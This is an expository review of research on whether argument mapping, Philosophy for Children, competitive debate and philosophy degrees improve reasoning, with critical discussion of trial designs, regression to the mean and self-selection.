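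A bigger problem is that the courses being compared also differ in their students, teachers, tests and hours of practice. Many of van Gelder's 26 studies are also unpublished. In the few comparisons with another active method, at Monash and Galway, mapping had no clear advantage. Intensive mapping courses may fairly be called "twice as effective" as ordinary ones, at least on the California test, but this is not good evidence that mapping works better than other ways of spending the same hours.

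### The missing trial

Van Gelder described an experiment that would settle this, in which a large number of students are randomly assigned to two courses that differ only in whether they use mapping. He wrote in 2015 that nobody had done it, partly because universities find it hard to run two versions of a course and assign students to them at random.

The trial was still missing when *Charting the field* (Chang, Lin and Hwang, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, found through a search in February 2024. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Chang and colleagues call for large randomised trials with standard tests. A trial would need about 400 students in each course to have a good chance of detecting an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations over an equally intensive course.

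Research has also been moving away from general reasoning. Eight of the 45 studies were about learning English as a foreign language, and only three were in philosophy. Maps were most often used to plan essays or understand readings.

Mapping courses mostly train students to find the structure of other people's arguments. Some courses also have students map their own, but the main tests don't measure whether students get better at inventing arguments. Cullen and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out how students get from analysing existing arguments to composing new ones.

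## Randomised trials of Philosophy for Children in schools

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods in English schools, has funded two large randomised trials of Philosophy for Children (P4C), a programme of guided classroom discussion of philosophical questions. In the first, P4C pupils seemed to make slightly more progress in reading and maths than pupils at other schools. The second, much larger trial found no effect on either subject. Both trials provide better evidence about P4C's effect on school test results than about its effect on reasoning, which the programme is mainly meant to improve.

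### What happens in a session

Matthew Lipman, an American philosophy professor, developed Philosophy for Children (P4C) in New Jersey around 1970. His version used specially written philosophical novels. Schools in the English trials followed a version from SAPERE, a non-profit society that trains teachers in P4C, and used ordinary stories, pictures and short films instead. *Philosophy for Children* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015), the report on the first trial, describes a session in ten stages, from agreeing the rules to reviewing how the discussion went.

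In a Philosophy for Children session, a class of nine-year-olds might sit in a circle and hear a story about a girl who reveals her friend's secret because the friend is in danger. The pupils think in silence for a minute, then compare ideas in pairs. Each small group then writes a question about the story that needs reasons to answer. The class discusses the questions and votes for one, such as "Is it ever right to break a promise?"

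For most of the discussion, anyone who agrees or disagrees must give a reason. One pupil might say that breaking promises is always wrong because nobody would trust you afterwards. The teacher could ask whether that is true of all promises or only some, and another pupil might bring up a promise to help someone steal. The teacher keeps the discussion going and should show that she would change her own mind if she heard a good argument. At the end, pupils sum up their views, which may have changed, and say what the class could do better next time.

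Lipman called a class that works like this a community of inquiry. The idea draws heavily on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that children learn to do alone what they have first done with other people. A pupil whose classmates keep asking for her reasons should start asking herself for them. Higher scores in reading or maths are a lot to expect from an hour of P4C a week, though, because pupils would have to keep asking themselves for reasons unprompted, and the habit would have to help them with comprehension questions and fractions.

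### The first English trial

Gorard and colleagues recruited 48 primary schools, all volunteers, where at least a quarter of pupils were, or had recently been, eligible for free school meals, a common measure of poverty in England. They randomly assigned 22 schools to start Philosophy for Children (P4C) in January 2013 and 26 to wait. Teachers had two days of training, and most schools then held one session a week, usually in place of a literacy lesson. The trial covered 3,159 pupils in Years 4 and 5, aged about eight to ten.

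The main outcome was progress between the national tests that pupils took at about seven and eleven, which the evaluators could measure for the 1,529 pupils in the older year group. P4C pupils made 0.12 standard deviations more progress in reading, 0.10 more in maths and 0.03 more in writing. The report gives the reading and maths effects as two months' extra progress. An effect of 0.12 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The effects were larger among pupils eligible for free school meals, at 0.29 in reading, 0.20 in maths and 0.17 in writing.

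Pupils in both year groups also took the Cognitive Abilities Test, which measures reasoning with words, numbers and shapes. For example, pupils might see the words "harp", "violin" and "cello" and choose which of five other words belongs with them. About 11% of pupils missed the second test. Among the rest, the P4C group gained 2.2 points and the comparison group 1.7, an effect size of 0.07. The gain came entirely from the verbal part of the test.

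Pupils eligible for free school meals made no gains on the reasoning test, although they had seemed to benefit most in reading and maths. If P4C raises school results by improving reasoning, these pupils should have gained on that test too. Gorard and colleagues could not explain the mismatch.

### Chance and an uneven start

The report gave no significance tests. Camden, in *EEF defends philosophy report*, quotes the maths teacher Andrew Old, who thought the results could easily be due to chance. The Foundation replied that its evaluators use various statistical approaches and that it had rated the findings only moderately secure, at three out of five.

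Old's concern was justified. If differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in pupils' progress, the 1,529 pupils would provide about as much information as 370 pupils assigned individually. The 95% confidence interval for the reading gain of 0.12 would then run from about −0.1 to 0.3. The evaluators had calculated their sample size assuming an effect of about 0.4.

In *Can 'Philosophy for Children' improve primary school attainment?*, the journal version of the report, Gorard, Siddiqui and See also calculate how many imaginary pupils with contrary results would have to be added to the comparison group to reduce the effect to zero. They get 91 for reading and 76 for maths, and conclude that chance or missing data are unlikely to explain the gains. But these numbers are just the effect size multiplied by the number of pupils in the comparison group (0.12 × 757 is about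 91). They would be the same if all the pupils had come from two schools, one of which happened to have a better Year 6 teacher. The check helps show whether missing pupils could matter, but it doesn't account for chance differences between the schools that got P4C and those that didn't.

Inglis (2015), in *Does teaching philosophy to children improve their reading, writing and mathematics achievement?*, raises a separate problem. The P4C pupils had, by chance, started behind in all three subjects. A group that scores low partly by chance tends to score closer to average next time (regression to the mean), so Inglis argues that the P4C group would have caught up somewhat even if the programme did nothing.

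The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. When scores are standardised, the correlation *r* between the two tests follows from the spread of the gains:

$$r = 1 - \frac{SD_{\text{gain}}^2}{2}$$

Reading gains had a standard deviation of 0.90, so *r* is about 0.60. A chance gap of 0.16 at age seven should shrink to about 0.10 by age eleven even if P4C had no effect.

| Subject | Gap at seven | Expected gap at eleven if P4C did nothing | Actual gap at eleven | Left for P4C to explain |
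|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Writing | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Maths | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

On this estimate, regression to the mean accounts for about half of the gains in reading and maths. The split is approximate because the correlations are for individual pupils, and school averages may behave differently. The remaining gains are small enough to be due to chance, though Inglis slightly overstates the case in saying that the results are exactly what one would expect from a programme with no effect. Pupils eligible for free school meals had the largest apparent gain in reading, and those in the P4C group had also started furthest behind, by 0.30.

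Gorard and colleagues reply that the differences at the start were too small to explain the results. They add that the whole advantage on the Cognitive Abilities Test came from pupils who started in the upper half, whereas regression to the mean should have lifted low scorers. This is a fair defence of the ability test result, because the P4C group's advantage only falls from 0.5 points to 0.4 when pupils are compared with others in the same half. But the groups started only 0.07 standard deviations apart on that test, less than half the gap in reading and maths, so the argument does not defend the reading and maths results.

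### The second English trial

The Foundation then paid for a larger trial, and a different organisation, the National Foundation for Educational Research, evaluated it. *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) reports on 198 schools, of which 75 received P4C and 123 carried on as usual. The schools again had many disadvantaged pupils. Weekly sessions began in September 2017, and the main outcome was how eleven-year-olds eligible for free school meals scored on the May 2019 reading test.

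Roy and Rennie (2017), in *Statistical Analysis Plan for Philosophy for Children*, set out the analysis before the results were in. The analysis adjusted for pupils' earlier scores and allowed for similarities between pupils in the same school, which deals with the main objections to the first trial. They calculated that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.125 among disadvantaged pupils.

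ISRCTN's *Evaluation of the effectiveness of philosophy for children* (2017), the trial's registry entry, gives the number of pupils as 7,677, while Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* gives 3,601. The smaller figure is probably the number eligible for free school meals.

P4C made no difference to reading among disadvantaged pupils. It also had no detectable effect on their maths, or on reading or maths across the whole year group. The Foundation gave the result its highest security rating, five out of five.

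The trial measured social skills by asking pupils to rate two statements from "not at all true" to "completely true". One was about being good at explaining their ideas, and the other about being able to work with people who disagree with them. P4C pupils' ratings were not significantly better. But 96% of teachers in the P4C schools thought that pupils had become more respectful of others' opinions, and 93% thought that they expressed their views more clearly.

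Neither the pupils' self-ratings nor the teachers' judgements are a very good measure. A pupil who has spent two years listening to articulate classmates may become a better speaker but also judge herself more harshly. The teachers had put a lot of work into P4C and had no comparison class, so they could easily mistake two years of growing up for an effect of the programme.

After two years, 35 of the 75 schools were not delivering P4C at the expected level, including six that had not delivered it at all. Teachers in the first trial had complained that other priorities crowded out P4C.

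The Foundation has no plans for a third trial, because P4C did not raise attainment. It says schools with other reasons for using P4C should not be put off, since reading and maths did not suffer. However, many schools did less P4C than planned, so the result is weaker evidence of what would happen if schools gave up a full hour every week.

### Why the two results differ

The two trials' results may not conflict much. After allowing for regression to the mean, the first trial suggests an effect of about 0.05 in reading and maths, with a wide margin of error. The second trial could easily have missed an effect that small. Chance and the groups' uneven starting points are enough to explain the difference. They also explain why the first trial's most striking result, an effect of 0.29 in reading for disadvantaged pupils, disappeared in the second, which was designed to detect effects less than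 half that size.

Poor delivery could have hidden a small effect but probably not a large one. If P4C worked only in the 40 schools that delivered it as expected, an effect of 0.12 in those schools would average 0.06 across all 75, which the trial probably would not have detected. An effect of 0.29 would average 0.15, which it probably would have detected. This assumes that the other 35 schools got no benefit, although 29 of them did at least some P4C.

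Programmes also often do worse when they expand, because the developers can give each school less attention. The Education Endowment Foundation's web page on the first trial, *Philosophy for Children*, now describes the trial as a test of whether P4C could work under the best possible conditions. But the 2015 report called it a test of whether P4C could work at scale, and ordinary teachers with two days of training led the sessions. In the second trial, SAPERE offered staff three days of training, with four more days for two people in each school, and offered each school seven days of coaching. Pupils were also due to have nearly two school years of sessions, compared with just over one in the first trial. Because the second trial was designed to provide more training and more P4C, scale is the least convincing of these explanations.

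### Tests of reasoning in Scotland and Texas

The second trial is strong evidence that adopting P4C does not raise reading or maths scores by a useful amount. It did not include a reasoning test, so it provides almost no evidence on whether P4C improves reasoning. The best-known evidence on that comes from Clackmannanshire, a small Scottish council area. Topping and Trickey (2007), in *Collaborative philosophical enquiry for school children*, gave the Cognitive Abilities Test to 105 ten-year-olds before and after 16 months of weekly sessions, and to 72 pupils who had normal lessons.

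Clackmannanshire Council's *Promoting Social and Cognitive Development through Collaborative Enquiry* reports that the philosophy pupils gained six points on average, while the other pupils gained none. Gorard and colleagues give the effect size as 0.7, ten times what they found with a later edition of the test in 48 English schools. The Scottish pupils came from only seven classes, so one or two unusually good teachers could have made a big difference to the result. Trickey also worked for the council that had introduced the programme.

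The council's evaluation also included films of six classes discussing a Greek fable, made before the programme and about seven months later. In the four classes that had done philosophy in between, pupils supported their opinions with reasons twice as often as before, and their share of the talking time rose from 41% to 66%. The other two classes did not change significantly. Discussing a story is closer to what P4C teaches than taking a multiple-choice test. But the teachers led the filmed discussions, and the teachers of the philosophy classes asked open-ended follow-up questions twice as often as before. Pupils may have given more reasons because their teachers asked for more. A better test would have someone else lead the discussion.

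Topping and Trickey tested the pupils again two years later, after they had moved to secondary school and stopped doing philosophy. According to *Collaborative philosophical inquiry for schoolchildren* (2007), the philosophy group had kept its gains. Complete scores were available for 71 of the 105 philosophy pupils and 44 of the other 72. Because the follow-up covered the same seven classes, it cannot show whether philosophy caused the original difference.

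A group in Texas repeated the experiment with the same materials. *Socrates in the schools from Scotland to Texas* (2015) reports that seventh-graders, aged 12 to 13, gained more than a comparison group after 22 to 26 weeks of sessions, but eighth-graders, who had about ten weeks, did not. The researchers attributed the eighth-graders' result to the shorter course. This is possible, but they did not assign year groups to different course lengths at random.

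Another problem with the seventh-grade result is that the groups differed before the programme began. In *Socrates in the schools*, Fair, Haas and colleagues followed up 133 of the 186 philosophy pupils and 50 of the 79 others three years later. Among those followed up, the philosophy pupils had averaged 100 before the programme and the others 90. Regression to the mean should have narrowed that gap, so it can't explain why the gap grew. But the researchers chose teachers at random, not pupils, and a stronger set of classes may well have improved faster even without the programme.

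The philosophy pupils had gained 14.4 points more than the comparison pupils by the end of the programme and 11.8 points more three years later, or about 0.44 and 0.36 standard deviations. Fair and colleagues conclude that the gains had not faded, but these averages suggest slight fading.

Gorard and colleagues suggested that their trial was too short to show the full benefit, since the Scottish pupils had 16 months of philosophy. The Texas result makes this less likely, because those pupils apparently made large gains in well under a year. The simpler explanation is that the small studies overestimated the effect. For the kind of reasoning in the Cognitive Abilities Test, the best estimate of the effect so far is 0.07, and the true effect could be zero. P4C might still help pupils judge arguments, which the test doesn't measure.

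### Pooled estimates and newer studies

Meta-analyses of P4C report much larger effects than either English trial:

- *Philosophy for children*, a 2004 review by Trickey and Topping, found an average effect of 0.43 across ten controlled studies with many kinds of outcome.
- Yan, Walters and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Philosophy for Children Programs*, pooled ten studies published between 2002 and 2016. The average was 0.58 overall and 1.06 for reasoning.
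- Kilby (2025), in *Philosophy for/with Children*, pooled 62 sets of data from 30 studies and found an effect of 0.89 on critical thinking.

An effect of 0.89 would be three times the average for critical thinking courses, which is hard to believe for an hour of discussion a week. The choice of test is one likely reason the figure is so high. Several P4C studies used the New Jersey Test of Reasoning Skills, which was written for Lipman's institute to measure what P4C teaches. Gorard and colleagues think the test favours pupils who have done P4C, and cite a review that found larger effects on it than on tests of literacy and numeracy.

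The ten studies that Yan's team pooled were also small. They had 1,509 pupils in total, fewer than the first English trial alone, so the average cannot include that trial's full results. Yan and Kilby both found larger effects outside Western countries. Teaching might work better there, but regional differences in study quality or publication bias could also explain the larger effects.

No randomised trial published since 2022 appears to have tested P4C's effect on reasoning in nearly as many schools as the 2021 trial, which had 198. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) review research on P4C and studies of university students, and conclude that evidence that philosophy itself improves thinking is still missing. The 2021 trial could have provided some at little extra cost. Researchers were already visiting schools to give pupils the social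 skills questionnaire, and could have added a short written task in which pupils assessed an unfamiliar argument, marked by people who did not know which schools had used P4C.

One small study did count good reasoning in classroom talk. In a comment on the Daily Nous article, Emma Worley describes how the Philosophy Foundation, with King's College London, compared ordinary philosophical discussion with discussion plus explicit teaching of critical thinking. Over 12 weeks, pupils' successful uses of critical thinking and reflection on their own thinking rose from 20.75 to 26.25 with discussion alone, and from 24 to 39.25 with the explicit teaching. This fits evidence from other courses that stating principles openly helps. But both groups did philosophy, so the study can't show how much of the rise came from philosophy and how much from pupils getting used to the discussions.

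## School records and field experiments on competitive debate

Competitive debaters get far more practice in arguing than pupils who discuss philosophy for an hour a week, and they face an opponent and a judge. In American cities, debaters do better at school than their classmates, and in Boston their reading scores were slightly higher in the years they debated. But these students were not randomly assigned to debate, and the reading tests did not test reasoning. Debating competitions do assign sides at random, and speakers there tend to start believing the side they were given.

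### A year of policy debate

Most of the school studies concern policy debate, in which students argue about a single resolution for a whole school year. The resolution might be that the United States should greatly reduce its arms sales. Students work in pairs to research the topic, prepare their own proposal, and prepare attacks on the proposals they expect from other teams.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates social programmes, describes a year of competitive debate in Chicago. It begins with a week-long workshop on the topic and the basics of debate. Students then practise for three to five hours a week and can enter six to eight tournaments. Each tournament has four to six 90-minute preliminary rounds before the knockout stage, so a student who entered every tournament would spend 36 to 72 hours in preliminary rounds.

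In each round, one pair argues for the resolution and the other argues against it. The first pair might propose ending arms sales to a government whose army has bombed civilians. Their opponents might read out an article arguing that the government would buy its bombs elsewhere. The first pair then has a few minutes to find a weakness in an article they may never have seen. They might point out that it was written before other countries stopped selling to that government. The speeches are timed, and the teams also cross-examine each other.

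Debaters have to take notes fast to keep up. Education Next's *Making the Case for Student Debate Leagues* describes a training exercise in which Boston students listened to Billy Joel's "We Didn't Start the Fire" and wrote down as many items from the lyrics as they could, and the winner got 55.

At the end of a debate, a judge assesses each side's research and persuasiveness and picks a winner. Students later read the judges' written ballots to see what to improve. Deliberate practice requires this kind of prompt feedback, but students learn from it what persuaded a judge, which may not be what was true.

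### Boston debaters compared with themselves

In *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, Schueler and Larned (2023) used ten years of Boston school records covering 3,515 students who had debated. Most joined in ninth grade, aged about 14, and debated for only one year. They were volunteers, and had better attendance and higher elementary-school reading scores than classmates who never joined, so a simple comparison of the two groups would overstate the effect of debate.

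Schueler and Larned instead compared each student's scores in years with debate and years without. In its simplest form, the method fits this equation:

$$\text{score}_{it} = a_i + b\,D_{it} + e_{it}$$

Here $a_i$ is the usual score of student *i*, $D_{it}$ is 1 if the student debated in year *t* and 0 if not, $e_{it}$ is everything else that affected the score that year, and *b* is the estimated effect of debate. Suppose a girl usually scores 0.30 standard deviations below the average for her grade, but only 0.10 below it in the year she debates. Her difference is 0.20, and *b* is roughly the average of such differences. A boy who scores 0.50 above average whether or not he debates contributes a difference of zero.

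The table gives the main results, from Education Next's *Resolved*, Schueler and Larned's own account of the study for general readers.

| Outcome | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, all debaters | Same students in years without debate | +0.13 SD |
| Reading, students who debated for one year | Same | +0.10 SD |
| Reading, students who debated for four years | Same | +0.14 SD |
| Reading, lowest quarter in elementary school | Same | +0.24 SD |
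| Reading, best readers in elementary school | Same | +0.10 SD |
| Test items on comprehension and analysis | Same | +0.10 SD |
| Test items on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation | Same | +0.06 SD |
| Maths | Same | No clear gain or harm |
| Graduated from high school within five years | Similar students at schools without debate | 80% against 68% |
| Entered college within two years of expected graduation | Similar students at schools without debate | 53% against 41% |

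Schueler and Larned describe the overall reading gain of 0.13 standard deviations as two-thirds of a year of learning. The gain sounds large in those terms because ninth-graders' reading improves by only about 0.19 standard deviations a year. Litan, Willingham and Schueler (2023), in *How competitive debate can improve public education*, add that reading programmes tested in randomised trials raise scores by only 0.05 on average. (This is Kimberly Willingham, who directs the Boston Debate League.) The comparison is a little unfair, because the Boston study was not randomised. Philosophy for Children also seemed to raise reading by 0.12 in its first English trial, but the effect disappeared in the second.

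Comparing students with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays the same from year to year, such as family background or primary school, but not of things that change when a student joins or leaves the team. A fourteen-year-old who gets interested in politics may join the debate team and start reading newspapers at the same time, and her reading would have improved even without the team. A student with trouble at home may quit debating and do badly on that year's tests, which also makes the debating years look better.

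Schueler and Larned checked for some of these problems. Leaving out students who debated for several years, or who started in ninth grade, made little difference, so the gain doesn't seem to come from students who chose a high school for its debate team. They also argue that if students had joined when they were starting to work harder in general, their maths scores should have improved too, but they didn't. This is a good argument against a general increase in effort, but it doesn't rule out a new interest in politics and reading, which might lead someone to join a debate team.

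Another bias works in the opposite direction. Students presumably keep some of what they learned after they leave the team, which raises their scores in later years without debate and makes the estimated effect too small. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

The gain also grows surprisingly little with experience. If each year of debate added another 0.10, students who debated for four years would average a gain of 0.25 over those years, instead of the observed 0.14. The few students who started in middle school and debated for five years gained 0.36, but this is weak evidence because the group was so small and committed. A one-off improvement seems more likely than steady growth in skill.

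Regression to the mean may partly explain the larger gain among weak readers, if their early scores are included in their years without debate. The best readers' scores should have fallen for the same reason, yet they rose by 0.10. So regression could explain some of the difference between the two groups, but not the overall gain.

Schueler and Larned think the larger gain on comprehension and analysis shows that debate develops critical thinking. The "analytical" items, however, test skills such as identifying the main idea of a passage or the evidence for a claim in it. Those skills are useful, but a student can find the evidence for a claim without judging whether that evidence is any good. The gains on the two kinds of item also differ by only 0.04.

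Students graduate only once, so Schueler and Larned could not compare debaters' graduation or college entry before and after they joined a team. Instead, they compared debaters with demographically similar students at schools without a team. Many of those students would not have joined a team if they could, and someone who gives up evenings and weekends for tournaments is probably less likely to drop out than someone with the same background who wouldn't. A rise of 12 percentage points in graduation also seems large for a programme that raised reading scores by 0.13 standard deviations and attendance by 1.7%. Partly because the college results are so large, Schueler and Larned acknowledge that self-selection could explain some or all of them.

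### Chicago, Baltimore and older research

Earlier studies found larger differences but did less to correct for self-selection. In Chicago, Susannah Anderson and Briana Mezuk compared 2,449 students who had entered at least one debate tournament between 1997 and 2007 with 9,730 others from the same schools. CrimeSolutions reports that debaters scored higher on every part of the ACT, a college admission test marked out of 36, with leads of 1.57 points in reading, 1.42 in English, 0.98 in science and 0.55 in maths.

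Anderson and Mezuk adjusted for differences such as sex, age and the risk of dropping out, but not for motivation. The maths result gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If debate does little for maths, as the Boston study suggests, then debaters' 0.55-point advantage in maths reflects how much stronger they were to begin with. Subtracting 0.55 points from their reading advantage would remove about a third of it.

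CrimeSolutions also reports that debaters were "3.1 times more likely" to graduate. That can't be literally true if more than a third of the other students graduated. The figure is probably an odds ratio, which Anderson and Mezuk's method, logistic regression, produces. If 70% of the other students graduated, odds 3.1 times as high would mean that 88% of debaters did.

An earlier paper by Mezuk on black male students linked debate to college readiness in English and reading but not in maths or science. Cavanagh (2009) reports in *Student Debates Linked to Gains in Urban Achievement* that students who debated more also gained more. Debate may have caused these gains, but students who are doing well at something also tend to keep doing it.

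Shackelford used ten years of records to study debaters in Baltimore elementary and middle schools. The abstract, reprinted by Education Research Report (2019), links debate to higher test scores, less chronic absence and a better chance of getting into a selective high school. These results are not fully independent, because children with good scores and attendance are more likely to get into selective schools anyway.

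None of these studies used a critical thinking test. A 1999 meta-analysis by Allen and colleagues pooled studies that measured critical thinking after communication training, including public speaking classes and debate. Training correlated with critical thinking at .18 in studies that followed students over time and .20 in studies that compared groups once. These correlations correspond to effect sizes of about 0.37 and 0.41, slightly above the average of 0.30 for critical thinking courses. Competitive speech and debate had the largest effect, but self-selection could explain that.

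Allen's team misleadingly described the result as a 44% increase in critical thinking ability. A correlation of .18 is equivalent to 59% of trained students and 41% of untrained students scoring above the overall median. Since 59 is 44% more than 41, the figure compares how many students in each group score above the median, rather than measuring how much their critical thinking improved.

Researchers could address self-selection by randomly assigning whole classes to debate. A University of Bergen trial, registered as *Academic Debate* (2017) and listed as completed, introduced elements of debate into high school curricula to measure the effect on critical thinking. Other studies still use weaker designs. For example, *Enhancing Evidence-Based Writing and Critical Thinking Skills of High School Students* (Aarar and Pérez Valverde, 2025) used a quasi-experiment to study debating over Zoom.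 A trial in ordinary classes would also include students who would never volunteer for debate, and Schueler and Larned say their study can't predict how debate would affect those students.

### Speakers who come to believe their side

Debate might improve students' arguments without making them better at finding out what is true. A debater who notices a flaw in her own case has good reason to keep quiet about it. If she does this often, she may stop noticing such flaws.

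Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested whether arguing for a side changes what speakers believe. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international parliamentary debating competitions, where speakers learn the motion and their randomly assigned side only 15 minutes before the start and may not do research. Because the assignment is random, any difference in belief between the two sides must come from it, apart from sampling error.

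The surveys asked how likely certain factual claims were to be true and offered a cash prize for accuracy. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one claim was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the border-free Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. If true, this would support the motion.

Before speakers learned their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, speakers assigned to argue for the motion thought that facts favouring it were about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than speakers assigned to argue against it did. Speakers also thought their side was about 6 points more likely to win most of the *other* debates on the same motion, so this was not just confidence in their own speaking. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation.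 When speakers divided money between charities, their assigned side made no clear difference before the debate and a small one afterwards.

An hour of debate did not bring the two sides closer together. Speakers listened to each other, since the number of arguments they could count for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. After the debates, the gap between the sides was still 5 points on the facts and had risen to 8 points on who would win, though neither change was statistically significant. By the second day of the online competitions, the gap on the facts was still about 80% of its size right after the debates.

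The gap on the facts was about 4 points among the more experienced half of debaters and 10 points among the rest, while the gap in confidence was much the same in both groups. The more experienced debaters may have had a smaller gap on the facts because debating teaches people to resist the bias, or because people who resist it keep debating. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference.

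One cause seems to be that speakers think of more arguments for their own side, almost one more on average, and don't account for having searched harder for those arguments. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this explains 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs.

The prizes also reveal how accurate the speakers were. A speaker's chance of winning was

$$1 - (p - o)^2$$

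where *p* is the probability the speaker gave and *o* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Anyone who answered 50% to every question would have had a 75% chance. Debaters at the online competitions had about a 65% chance, and the judges, who answered the same factual questions without having a side to defend, had 69%. So both groups were too sure of themselves about obscure facts, and having a side to defend probably made the debaters a little worse. There was no comparison with people who don't debate, so this doesn't show that debating makes people overconfident.

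### Arguing both sides

Defenders of debate can reply that a policy debater has to attack and defend the same resolution many times over a season, so the biases from different rounds might cancel out. She also has to learn the best arguments for views she rejects. The competition experiments don't test this, because each speaker argued only one side of each motion, after 15 minutes of preparation.

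They do offer one hint that it may be true. Before the debates, speakers whose politics matched a motion gave answers about 4.6 points more favourable to it on the factual questions. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political differences shrank because many people had argued against their own politics. This is plausible, but the fall of 3.2 points could be chance, since its standard error is about 2.2 if the two estimates are treated as independent. Hearing the other side might also have been enough, without arguing for it.

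There is more direct evidence from classrooms. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of political dialogue with AI, cites experiments in which students who played devil's advocate became less polarised. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) concerns a related exercise, in which people try to state their opponents' views well enough to pass for one of them. It found no sign that debate harmed attitudes overall when the rules and incentives rewarded good arguments and understanding the other side. These incentives differ from those in competitive debate, where the prize is for winning.

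These studies mostly measure how far apart people's opinions are or how they feel about their opponents, not how well they judge arguments. A student who argues against their own belief may well end up closer to the truth if the belief is false, but may become less sure of it if it is true. A measure of polarisation would count both changes as improvements.

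## University students followed by subject, with philosophy majors in detail

Philosophy students practise argument for years, usually without being assigned a side to defend. In the United States they do better than most other students on graduate admission tests, as philosophers have pointed out since the 1980s. Part of this lead exists before they take any philosophy courses. The largest study so far still finds an advantage after adjusting for earlier test scores, and studying philosophy probably causes some of that advantage. Research on other subjects suggests that students mostly improve at the kinds of reasoning their subject uses.

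### Good scores in the first week

Jonathan Livengood and colleagues reported in 2010 that people trained in philosophy did better than other equally educated people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In 2024, Prinzing and Vazquez found the same pattern in data Nick Byrd had collected from 678 adults, partly by advertising on philosophy blogs. Among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's or master's, those who had studied philosophy did much better on reflection questions and on a short logic test. Among people with doctorates or professional degrees, philosophers did no better than doctors and lawyers, but both groups scored so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference.

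Prinzing and Vazquez tested whether philosophy teaching was responsible for philosophers' lead in reflection. They gave four trick questions to 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. One question asked what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place (the answer is second). The students gave more correct answers than any comparison group of American adults, including people with graduate degrees. Prinzing and Vazquez therefore suspect that the lead is mostly or entirely due to self-selection.

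These students had received almost no philosophy teaching, so teaching can't explain their high scores. The comparison also doesn't prove that philosophy attracts unusually reflective people, because Chapel Hill is a selective university and students in the first week of a chemistry course there might have done just as well.

A few researchers have followed students through a single semester. Brian Burke and colleagues found in 2014 that a philosophy class did better than psychology students at the start and end of the semester, but neither group improved significantly. In 2023, Kerem Oktar and colleagues compared 137 students on an introductory ethics course with 62 psychology students. The ethics students changed their views more on questions such as whether it is permissible to eat meat, and said they relied less on intuition to answer them. Prinzing and Vazquez analysed the same students'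 answers about their general habits and found that the ethics students' preference for deliberation had risen, but so had their preference for intuition, and their open-mindedness had not changed.

This shows that a course can change students' opinions, but not that the new opinions are better supported. In 2024, Prinzing and Vazquez concluded that there was no strong evidence on whether philosophy makes people better thinkers.

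### Philosophy majors compared with other graduates

A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez had much better data. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025) used surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students answered one survey at the start of their first year and another at the end of their last. They reported their scores on the SAT, a college admission test. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, or the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a general admission test for postgraduate study.

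Students who graduated in 2010 or later instead rated themselves on two scales in both surveys. For the Habits of Mind scale, they reported how often they did things like supporting their opinions with a logical argument or exploring a topic that no class required. For the Pluralistic Orientation scale, they rated how good they were at things like tolerating other beliefs and being open to challenge.

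Philosophy majors differed from other students from the start. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. The odds were 34% greater for a one standard deviation higher score on Habits of Mind, and 13% greater for Pluralistic Orientation. SAT maths scores did not significantly predict majoring in philosophy.

To allow for this, Prinzing and Vazquez used covariate adjustment, which subtracts the lead that philosophy majors' starting scores would predict:

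$$\text{adjusted difference} = (Y_P - Y_O) - b\,(X_P - X_O)$$

Here *X* is a group's average score at the start and *Y* is its average at the end, for philosophy majors (*P*) and others (*O*). The slope *b* is how many more points students tend to score at the end for each extra point they scored at the start.

Suppose philosophy majors average 600 on the verbal SAT and other majors average 550, and the two groups later average 590 and 520 on the verbal GRE. If *b* is 0.7, the 50-point SAT lead predicts a 35-point GRE lead. The actual GRE lead is 70 points, so the degree might explain the other 35.

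The real results, with both parts of the SAT taken into account for the admission tests, were these:

| Outcome | Philosophy majors, adjusted | Others, adjusted | Effect size | Philosophy's rank among majors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 | 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 | 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | No significant difference | | | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | | | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
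| Pluralistic Orientation | | | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The first two effect sizes look larger than they would on the usual scale. The 33-point difference on the GRE Verbal is 0.48 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is about 69 points, but it was more than 100 among everyone who took the GRE in those years. Prinzing and Vazquez probably divided by the standard deviation among students with the same SAT scores, which is smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation for all test takers gives about 0.3 for the GRE Verbal and about 0.2 for the LSAT, which has a standard deviation of about 10 points. These effects are still respectable, since they come on top of the growth that students in all majors share.

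The exact rankings deserve less weight because some majors had few students, which makes their averages imprecise. One commenter on Daily Nous' *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers* pointed out that pharmacy came second on the LSAT, but with a margin of error too wide for that ranking to mean much.

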